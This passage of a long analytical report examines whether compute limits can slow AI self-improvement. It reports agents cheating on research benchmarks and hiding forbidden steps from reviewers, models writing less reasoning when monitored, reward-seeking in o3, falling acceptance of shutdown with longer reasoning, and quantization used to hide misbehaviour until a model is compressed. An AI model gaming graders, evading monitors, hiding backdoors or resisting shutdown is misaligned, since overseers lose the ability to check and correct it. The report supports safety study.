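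The agents reduced all ten failures. On deception, their best methods closed an average of 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. The best method for each failure also improved scores on the hidden benchmark and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. But the comparison was unequal, because each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not revise it after seeing a result. The agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. It is fairer to conclude that agents can try many more methods than people can. Most of the agents' methods were variations on published ones, and Anthropic notes that 98% of the methods for sycophancy used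 a single known technique.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. So AI can already speed up safety research considerably when a benchmark measures the failure. But somebody has to notice the failure and build a good benchmark first, and some failures are too new or too rare to have one.

Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with experienced researchers' preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper estimates that another human researcher would agree on 77%. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

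The test has only 92 pairs, so each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, and small differences between models mean little. The test also measures agreement with people, who may be wrong about which research will succeed. Human researchers agreed only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals, and the final test keeps only pairs with a clear difference in score. Still, skill at general agent tasks doesn't seem to make a model a good judge of safety research.

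Poor judgement also holds back AI systems in other kinds of research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals, based on literature up to 2025, with papers people published in four fields in 2026. The models often chose the same topics as people but rarely found the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind them in chance of success.

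This weakness might therefore slow capability research as much as safety research. However, a training method that doesn't make a model more capable usually scores poorly, so the laboratory drops it, whereas a safety method that only hides a problem can score very well. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) distinguishes this from a failure to find any solution. If no solution appears, the developers at least know that the next model isn't safe. If neither people nor AI systems notice an error in the research, the developers go ahead with false confidence. A well-presented but weak proposal makes that more likely.

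Cheating adds to the problem, and Chen and colleagues found it in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and others built training data to imitate a benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. Like the agents, the reviewer was Claude Opus 4.8, so it might share their blind spots. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because this model still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that later models may not.

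Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, is more optimistic about the process. *Alignment is not solved* describes how Claude took over more and more of his team's work during 2025, including writing most of the code and doing much of the transcript checking. Because the change looks gradual, he expects the team to adapt its safeguards along the way, but this works only if each step lasts long enough for the team to learn from it. He also accepts that tasks such as choosing good research directions might become the bottleneck.

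The second premise is therefore plausible for failures that are hard to measure but doubtful for those with good benchmarks. METR estimates that capability progress has doubled, but there is no similar estimate for safety research, so nobody knows how large the gap between them is.

### Whether scarce compute would favour safety work

If safety research needs more thinking and fewer large experiments than capability research, a shortage of chips should slow it less. Greenblatt's formula for software progress gives compute a weight of 0.45. Suppose that AI makes ten times as much research labour available while experiment compute stays fixed. The result depends on how heavily a field relies on compute:

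| Weight of compute | Speed-up of research |
|---|---|
| 0.2 (mostly thinking) | 10^0.8 ≈ 6.3 times |
| 0.45 (software progress, by Greenblatt's formula) | 10^0.55 ≈ 3.5 times |
| 0.7 (mostly large experiments) | 10^0.3 ≈ 2.0 times |

If experiment compute also grew tenfold, all three fields would progress ten times as fast. Scarce compute therefore helps safety research catch up only if that field's weight on compute is below 0.45. Nobody has measured that weight, and it must vary widely between kinds of safety work.

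The ten-failure study used very little compute. Training took around 750 GPU-hours in total, with about 150 half-hour attempts for each failure. If the GPUs ran at 35% of peak speed, that is about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 1/500,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4. The agents cost at most $960 for each failure (5 agents × 48 hours × $4). More chips would have allowed more attempts, but would not have shown which failures were missing from the list.

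Finding out whether a method works on the most capable models takes far more resources. In one test, Anthropic had the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods in 60 hours. The best one used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to perfect scores, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is some evidence that each model could help align a stronger successor, and the extra training cost little. But only a laboratory that had already paid to train the large model could run such a test.

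Anthropic did not check whether the improvement would survive a long period of further training on other tasks. To find out, a laboratory might have to repeat part of a very large training run with and without the method. Such safety research belongs near the bottom of the table, and a shortage of chips would slow it more than it would slow capability research.

Monitoring also needs compute, so it competes with the research agents for chips. If a laboratory runs ten times as many agents and wants to check the same share of their work, it needs about ten times as much compute for monitoring. Even if a chip shortage gives safety research an advantage in principle, managers may decide to use the chips they have for something else.

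### How much compute laboratories give to safety

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Leike, to find a way to control AI systems much smarter than people. It publicly pledged the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote at the time that his team had struggled to get compute. Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its compute budget never came close to 20%.

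The pledge was also smaller than it sounds, because it excluded compute that OpenAI acquired later. If the pledge referred to the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2023, fourfold annual growth over the next two years would have reduced it to 1.25% of OpenAI's total (20% ÷ 16).

More recent figures don't list safety separately. Tom's Hardware's estimate for Anthropic in the first half of 2026 includes at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use, and OpenAI's 2025 figures are split roughly evenly between research and serving users. Any figure for safety would depend on what counts as safety work, since training a model to be honest makes it both safer and easier to sell.

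The size of the share would matter most for the largest tests. One percent of Anthropic's $5.93 billion would be $59 million, enough to repeat the ten-failure study thousands of times. Repeating full training runs would take a larger share. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. If that is right, a safety team with 20% of that budget could have repeated all of those runs twice, while a team with 1.25% could have repeated about an eighth of them once.

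## How the amount and type of compute change a model's behaviour

More compute can leave people less time to check a model, and it can also change how the model behaves and how much of that behaviour a check reveals. The effect depends on where the compute goes. Pretraining compute trains a model to predict text. Reinforcement-learning compute then trains it on tasks, strengthening whatever behaviour earned a high score. Inference compute sets how long the finished model can reason about each request. The number format sets how many bits a chip uses for each number, and so how coarsely the chip rounds. A laboratory can change each of the four without changing the others, and their effects don't all go in the same direction.

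### Pretraining and unwritten reasoning

Most leading models write out their intermediate reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers have a second model read this text for signs of deception or sabotage. This method works only if a model has to write down the reasoning that matters. If it can plan several steps ahead without writing anything, the second model can't check that planning.

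Developers track pretraining with a measure called perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. Small changes in perplexity have come with very large changes in what models can do. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that the logarithm of perplexity on the company's own code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to solve major open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the last model (e^−0.99 ≈ 0.37 and e^−0.76 ≈ 0.47).

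*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2026) found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reasoned better without writing their reasoning down, and that some architecture changes had the same effect. Wang and colleagues studied models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. They could not directly measure how easy future models will be to monitor, so they used two proxies. These were how well a model solves problems with no chain of thought, and its controllability, which is how well it can change the way it writes its reasoning when told to. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also found a strong correlation between lower perplexity and better unwritten reasoning, and points to reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. Such a model passes its data through the same layers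 several times, so it can do more computation before it writes each token.

Difficulty in monitoring a model is linked to lower perplexity rather than to the number of chips. Better algorithms lower perplexity on the same hardware, so a laboratory could end up with models that are harder to monitor without adding chips. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its models' perplexity in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

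There are reasons for caution about the two substitutes. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control over their written reasoning were no better in some tests at getting past a monitor. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) finds that larger models follow their written steps more closely than smaller ones, whatever further training they have had. Both results could be true, since a model may be able to solve many problems without writing out steps and still rely on the steps when it does write them. Even so, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

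More pretraining can also widen the gap in ability between a model and its overseer. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treated supervision as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger model. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, where a 400-point lead means winning about 10 contests out of 11. They had language models play four games. In one, the stronger model hides a backdoor in a program and the overseer looks for it. In another, the overseer judges a debate.

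A laboratory could try to close the gap in stages, with each trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, however. Three stages that each work 80% of the time succeed together only 51% of the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). With a total gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues calculated these chances of success for oversight in stages:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
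|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (a game of hidden identities) | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chances fall further as the gap grows. The spread between games matters as much as the low numbers, because it suggests that people can make supervision easier by choosing its form. These estimates also depend on the assumption that the stronger model is trying to win. In Anthropic's more encouraging test, Claude Sonnet 5 helped to align an early version of a stronger model that nobody had trained to resist.

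### Reinforcement learning and the grader

During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores each attempt. A model can earn high scores by doing what its developers want, or by working out what the grader checks and doing that. The two look the same to an observer as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took checkpoints (saved versions) from early and late in a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents, such as memos and articles, describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty. They trained the other copy on documents describing the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding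 task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often each copy broke that promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behaviour depended much more than the early version's on what it expected to score well. It had not simply become less honest, since it broke fewer promises than the early version when it believed the grader valued honesty. This is a problem for safety testing, because such a model could behave well in any test whose grader it expects to reward good behaviour.

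The test worked only when the documents gave the grader and another party opposing preferences. In preliminary trials, Højmark and colleagues gave models only one party's preference, and the models tended to assume that everyone else shared it. For example, a model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style and inferred that the leadership favoured it too. With two opposed parties, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models was trying to please.

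The method was also tried on harmless questions of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users, developers and an invented European law. When the documents set two of these three against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training, so the extra training did not just make the model more responsive to whatever it read. In gpt-oss-120b, a separate open model, training that taught it to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

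This is good evidence about one run, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning always has this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo and o3 are very different models with different training, so the failed replication doesn't refute the original result. It does suggest that the effect depends on more than whether a model had reinforcement learning, perhaps on the amount, the kind of tasks or the model's ability.

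Training on more varied tasks may make a model more likely to seek reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The framework predicts that, at a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. In a simpler model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

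Suppose, as a rough example, that a training run has 1,000 rounds, and that each round in which a strategy succeeds makes it 1% more common relative to the alternatives. A narrow habit, such as always sorting a list first, helps in only one environment. Working out what the grader will reward helps in every environment, but this strategy starts out 1,000 times rarer than the narrow habit.

| Number of environments | Rounds that strengthen each narrow habit | Reward-seeking relative to the habit at the end |
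|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | a thousandth as common |
| 2 | 500 | about a seventh as common |
| 10 | 100 | about 8 times as common |
| 100 | 10 | about 19 times as common |

Every row uses the same amount of compute. Dividing it among more environments leaves each narrow habit fewer rounds to grow, while reward-seeking gains from all 1,000 rounds. The example assumes that the habit of thinking about the grader carries over perfectly from one environment to the next, which may not happen in real models. It also leaves out honest general strategies, such as trying to do what the user asked, which work in many environments too and would gain in the same way wherever the grader rewards them. Variety on its own therefore favours general strategies, and the quality of the graders helps determine which of them becomes strongest.

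Reinforcement learning may also affect how far a model can disguise its reasoning, but findings from 2026 conflict on the direction of the effect. In a March study, researchers told models to reason under odd restrictions, such as answering a genetics question without writing the word "chromosome". According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, most models managed this in their chain of thought less than 10% of the time, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers cut the success rate by more than 90%. OpenAI considered the low scores good news. By November, Wang and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase this control.

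The newest models have much more of it. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, in chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens. These models also differ in pretraining, architecture and many other ways, so the rise can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as Sol. A model can therefore behave better on average while its reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to the cases where it behaves badly.

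### Longer reasoning

Inference compute is the easiest of the four to change, since a developer can often let a finished model reason for longer by changing one setting. Longer reasoning helps oversight in one respect. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, found that monitors generally scored higher when the chain of thought was longer. The score is the share of bad behaviour that a monitor catches multiplied by the share of good behaviour that it correctly lets pass. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad behaviour and lets 80% of the good behaviour pass scores 0.72, while one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

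A developer can use more inference compute to make a model somewhat easier to oversee. A small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor but costs more to run, as Inc. Russia notes. If inference chips are scarce or answers have to come quickly, the developer has a reason to choose the larger model, even though people can see less of its reasoning. In that case, a chip shortage would make a self-improving system harder to monitor, even if it also slowed the system down.

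Reading a model's reasoning may not remain an option for monitoring it, because a larger token allowance helps a monitor only if the model uses it to write out its reasoning. When researchers told GPT-6 Astra that someone was monitoring its chain of thought, it sometimes wrote much less. Financial Express reports that, at the highest reasoning settings, some of its successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning, only commands to its tools.

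Longer reasoning doesn't always improve answers. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned. Some were simple questions with a distraction added. In one, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, and that there is a 61% probability that the apple is a Red Delicious, and is then asked how many fruits it has. Claude models became more distracted by the irrelevant number as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's models resisted such distractions, but when a question merely resembled a famous problem, they tended to apply that problem's solution.

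In another task, models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. They relied sensibly on hours of study when they reasoned little, but as they reasoned more, they gave increasing weight to less useful facts that seemed relevant, such as sleep and stress. Showing the models a few worked examples largely corrected this.

In one test that bears directly on safety, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being switched off, and the share of its answers that accepted this fell from 60% to 47% as it reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning may reveal a preference that short answers hide, or it may lead the model to form one. Either way, a test with short reasoning would overstate how often the same model accepts being switched off when it has a larger reasoning budget. But the researchers chose these tasks because they expected problems, and the models are now more than a year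 old. On most hard problems, more reasoning still improves the result.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele, Gema and colleagues, asks what the remaining errors look like. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a systematic error, or bias. One that gives a different wrong answer each time has a high variance. The paper defines incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance:

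incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal poses a different danger from one that acts erratically, or incoherently. Hägele and colleagues found that, across all the tasks and leading models they tested, failures were more incoherent when the models had spent longer reasoning or acting. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often no more coherent than smaller models and sometimes less. They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

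That conclusion needs some care because incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when both bias and variance fall. Suppose a short attempt has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, and a long attempt has a squared bias of 2 and a variance of 3. Incoherence rises from 40% to 60%, although the total error halves. A small remaining bias could also be the dangerous part of the error if it is a bias towards sabotage.

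Coherence improved slightly when a developer raised the reasoning budget, so the result doesn't mean that more inference compute makes a model erratic. Incoherence rose sharply when a model reasoned for much longer than it usually did on the same problem, which may be a sign that it was not making progress. Using inference compute to average several independent attempts also made the outcome more coherent, but this is little help for actions that can't be averaged, such as deleting a file.

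### Number formats and safety training

Chips run faster and use less memory when each number has fewer bits. Developers usually do much of a model's training with 16-bit numbers, then often quantise the model before serving it to users, which means rounding its weights to 8 or 4 bits. The common 4-bit floating-point format can represent only eight sizes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The chip multiplies each small block of weights by a shared scale factor to cover a wider range.

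This rounding can undo training that changed the weights only slightly. Suppose that safety training moves a weight from 1.10 to 1.20, measured in units of the scale factor. The two values differ in 16 bits, but both round to 1 in 4 bits, so the change is lost. A change from 1.20 to 1.30 would instead grow from 0.1 to 0.5, because 1.20 rounds down to 1 and 1.30 rounds up to 1.5.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect for unlearning, which is further training that tries to make a model forget certain material, such as private data. Unlearning usually makes only small changes to the model, to avoid damaging the rest of its knowledge. With methods designed to protect the model's other abilities, models kept an average of 21% of the forbidden knowledge at full precision, but 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Anyone who tested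 only the full-precision version would have believed that most of the knowledge was gone.

Other kinds of safety training seem more robust. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) compared compressed models with their originals on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy and fairness. The 4-bit models were about as trustworthy as the originals, and some moderate rounding even improved the scores for ethics and fairness. At 3 bits, trustworthiness fell markedly. These models were much smaller and older than the ones that now do AI research, so the damage may now start at a different point.

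A developer could also exploit the rounding. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira and colleagues first trained a model to misbehave, for example by writing insecure code. They then worked out how far each full-precision weight could move and still round to the same 4-bit value, and trained the misbehaviour away within those limits. The full-precision model looked harmless, but the misbehaviour returned when a user quantised it. An AI system that prepared its successor's weights could use the same method to hide misbehaviour from a safety test, though nobody has reported such a case.

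### Whether a safety test carries over to another chip

A model can answer the same prompt differently even with the same weights and number format, again because of rounding. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 changes nothing. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and a single chip also changes the order when it serves a different number of users at once, because it divides the work differently.

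The errors are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and everything after it can then change too. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked one model 1,000 times to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, with all deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the code to add numbers in the same order regardless of the number of users, all 1,000 responses matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fastest version of this code took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the ordinary code.

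That fix makes results repeatable on one kind of chip, but not across different kinds. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested different GPU types, GPU counts and numbers of requests processed together, again with no deliberate randomness. For one 7-billion-weight reasoning model using 16-bit numbers, accuracy varied by up to 9% and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. Calculating with 32-bit numbers removed nearly all the variation. Reasoning models are especially sensitive because their long chains of thought give a small difference more time to spread.

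This variation between chips is mostly noise in a safety test. If a model breaks a promise in 9% of 300 runs on one chip, it should do so at a similar rate on another, although not in the same runs. Faults in the serving software are more worrying because they can change behaviour systematically on one platform but not on others.

Anthropic described three such faults in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025). At the time, it served Claude on GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips:

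- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests, but after a routine change it reached 16% in the worst hour.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on TPU servers made Claude occasionally write unlikely tokens, such as Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer.
- Also from 25 August, new code exposed a hidden fault in the software that translates programs for TPUs. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could disagree about which token was the most likely, and the system sometimes dropped the best one altogether.

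Anthropic's routine evaluations did not catch the faults, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The symptoms also differed between platforms, which made users' complaints look contradictory. To fix the third fault, the company switched to an exact method of choosing tokens and did more of the calculation in 32-bit precision, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

None of these faults made Claude pursue a harmful aim, but they show that a test can easily miss a problem. When 0.8% of requests were going to the wrong servers, a tester sending 100 independent prompts had a 45% chance of never reaching one (0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45). In practice, the routing tended to send the same user back to the same server, so some testers might have met the fault repeatedly and others not at all.

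A safety result is therefore likely to hold on another platform if the weights and number format are the same, the software works correctly and the result is an average over many runs. It is much less reliable after a change to a format with fewer bits. This matters most for very fast specialised chips. Taalas has said its first chip stores Llama 3.1 8B with a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights, and Hong and colleagues saw trustworthiness fall at 3 bits.

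Rare failures are the hardest to rule out. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one run in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. A laboratory that serves the model on four kinds of chip and wants the same confidence about each needs about 12,000 runs, and must repeat them whenever it changes the model, the number format or the serving code.

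## Whether limits on chips can limit self-improvement

If self-improvement moves too fast for people to check, a government could try to slow it by limiting compute. Algorithms are easy to copy and researchers can change jobs, but somebody has to manufacture, sell, power and cool an AI chip. Nvidia designs most of the best chips, TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 33,000 H100s for 100 days at 35% utilisation, and it is hard to buy that many chips unnoticed.

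The number of chips a company has shows how much computation it could do, but not what the computation is for. On the same day, one GPU can answer customers, run an AI system that does AI research, and help train that system's successor. A limit on self-improvement therefore has to restrict either the total number of chips, which would also restrict every other use of AI, or particular uses of them, which are much harder to observe.

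### The thresholds in force

Laws so far have given developers extra duties when they train a model with more than a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold. The two best-known thresholds don't forbid anyone from training a larger model.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) dates the duties on general-purpose models from August 2025 and the Commission's power to fine their developers from 2 August 2026. An amendment in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act, but Mondaq's *EU Digital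 Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that it did not delay the rules for the largest models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. These developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way of collecting evidence for later policy. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

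Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is well above both thresholds. But a self-improving system does much of its work before its developer releases it, and the European duties mainly concern models on the market. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with both laws, applies its risk procedures to released models and only "in some cases" to models used internally.

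### How better algorithms erode a threshold

As algorithmic efficiency improves, developers can reach the same capability with less compute. The time it takes for a capability to fall below a threshold is:

years = ln(compute needed now ÷ threshold) ÷ ln(yearly growth in efficiency)

A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years if efficiency triples every year (ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1), or after one year if efficiency grows tenfold every year. The table applies the same formula to a model as capable as Grok 4, counting from when xAI trained Grok 4.

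| Yearly growth in efficiency | Falls below California's threshold | Falls below the EU's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | after 1.5 years | after 3.6 years |
| 10 times | after 0.7 years | after 1.7 years |

These times would be longer if much of the efficiency gain appeared only in very large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer.

When a law uses a compute threshold only to trigger duties, efficiency gains mostly let companies behind the leaders escape those duties. The leading laboratories keep spending more on training, so their newest models stay above the threshold, while a smaller company can later build an equally dangerous model below it. Efficiency gains are a bigger problem for a cap. If a government banned all training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a laboratory at the limit could still increase its effective compute 27-fold in three years if efficiency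 tripled annually, or 1,000-fold if it grew tenfold annually.

To keep the threshold at the same level of capability, regulators would have to lower it by about 9% a month in the slower case and 17% in the faster one. After five years of the slower case, California's threshold would be about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s can perform in two weeks. The law would then apply to many universities and small companies. Raising the threshold instead would exempt them, but it would also exempt more dangerous models.

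The framework behind Anthropic's draft federal bill covers only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Research spending is a better sign of self-improvement than the size of one training run, and more efficient algorithms don't necessarily reduce that spending. But a company that spent billions on experiments without training a very large model would still fall outside the framework.

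### Capping research instead of training runs

A cap on single training runs would miss most of a laboratory's research. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs behind released models accounted for less than a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024.

Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress grows with labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, can be used to roughly compare caps. Suppose AI does all of a laboratory's research, and the laboratory uses 10 of its 100 units of compute for a final training run, 45 to run AI researchers and 45 for experiments. A law then cuts one of these uses to a tenth of its compute, and the laboratory moves the spare chips to whatever research the law still allows.

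| What the law cuts to a tenth | Pace of software progress afterwards |
|---|---|
| The final training run | 1.1 times the old pace |
| Compute for AI researchers | 0.38 times |
| All 100 units | 0.1 times |

The cap on the final training run would slightly speed up the search for better algorithms, because it would leave more chips for research. But the next model would have only a tenth of the training compute. At the recent tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, that would be a one-time setback of about a year.

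In November 2026, California's government proposed giving the state authority to limit recursive self-improvement, alongside independent testing and emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The podcast host Rob Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would report every quarter how they divide their compute, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. The legislature has not yet turned these recommendations into a bill.

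If a cap limits AI researchers to a share of a company's chips, the amount of research it allows grows with the company. Suppose a company with a million H100 equivalents may use 10% of them to run AI researchers. If its stock of chips quadruples in a year and its models come to need a third as much compute to run, the same 10% can do 12 times as much research. A cap on the number of chips would prevent the fourfold increase from added chips but not the threefold increase from efficiency, so the state would have to keep lowering it, as with a training threshold.

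Wiblin also warns that the law must define AI research so that companies can't evade the cap by relabeling their work. Even an honest company would find its work difficult to classify, because one coding agent may fix a customer's problem and then improve the training software. Applying the cap to safety research would slow the work that the extra time is supposed to allow, but exempting it would require somebody to decide whether training a model to follow instructions better is safety work, a capability gain, or both.

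The governor's announcement describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its successor without human input. A law limited to that description could miss a laboratory where people approve each step but AI does nearly all the work. The compute share avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on whether a person is involved.

### Limits on pace, and treaties

A government could limit how fast models improve instead of limiting the inputs. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). More efficient algorithms would not weaken such a rule, because their effects would show up in the measured capability.

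A law could use the Epoch Capabilities Index to limit how much a laboratory's models improve each year. Each 2.72-fold gain in effective compute adds 6.5 points to the index, so the recent tenfold yearly gain adds about 15 points a year. If the law allowed 15 points a year and a laboratory began to improve its models 1.9 times as fast, it would reach the limit in a little over six months and then have to wait. However, the index could understate progress, because models can improve at research without improving equally on its benchmarks, and companies would have a reason to avoid high scores. A developer may also find out that a model is over the limit only after training it, when the law could restrict the model's use but not prevent its creation.

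Dario Amodei published a simpler version on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors. This would set a minimum generation time, in Ord's sense, and limit a single chain of models to six generations a year with a 60-day wait or four with a 90-day wait. METR's study of Anthropic took 78 days, so reviewers working at that speed could finish within 90 days but not 60.

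The wait would not limit how much each generation improves on the last, and the previous model could keep doing research during it. Critics quoted by Common Dreams don't think Amodei's plan would stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban superintelligent AI outright.

Any of these rules may take effect too late. Wiblin notes that a law California passes next year would normally take effect in January 2028, whereas he thinks full self-improvement might be possible by the summer of 2027. The state could act sooner with a two-thirds majority or a special session. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. A threshold based on today's models would be out of date by then, because efficiency would have grown about fivefold if it triples each year, or 32-fold if it grows tenfold each year.

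The older objection is that rules to slow AI would fail because countries compete, as some people thought nuclear controls had failed. Shulman (2009) considered this argument in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*. A treaty could limit the problem by covering the main rivals together. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty in 2025 that restricts some AI research as well as the size of training runs. Restricting research deals directly with the erosion of chip limits, but it requires governments to police ideas, which are much harder to count than chips.

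*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that the United States could usefully start with a limit of its own, which would also slow China because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. This is plausible to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American work, but the rest of that progress would continue and the American lead would shrink. Export controls may help with that. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, suggests that stricter controls on chips would strengthen the American position in treaty negotiations by giving China something to gain from an agreement, although China could also respond by building up its own chip industry.

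### Which chips a limit would have to cover

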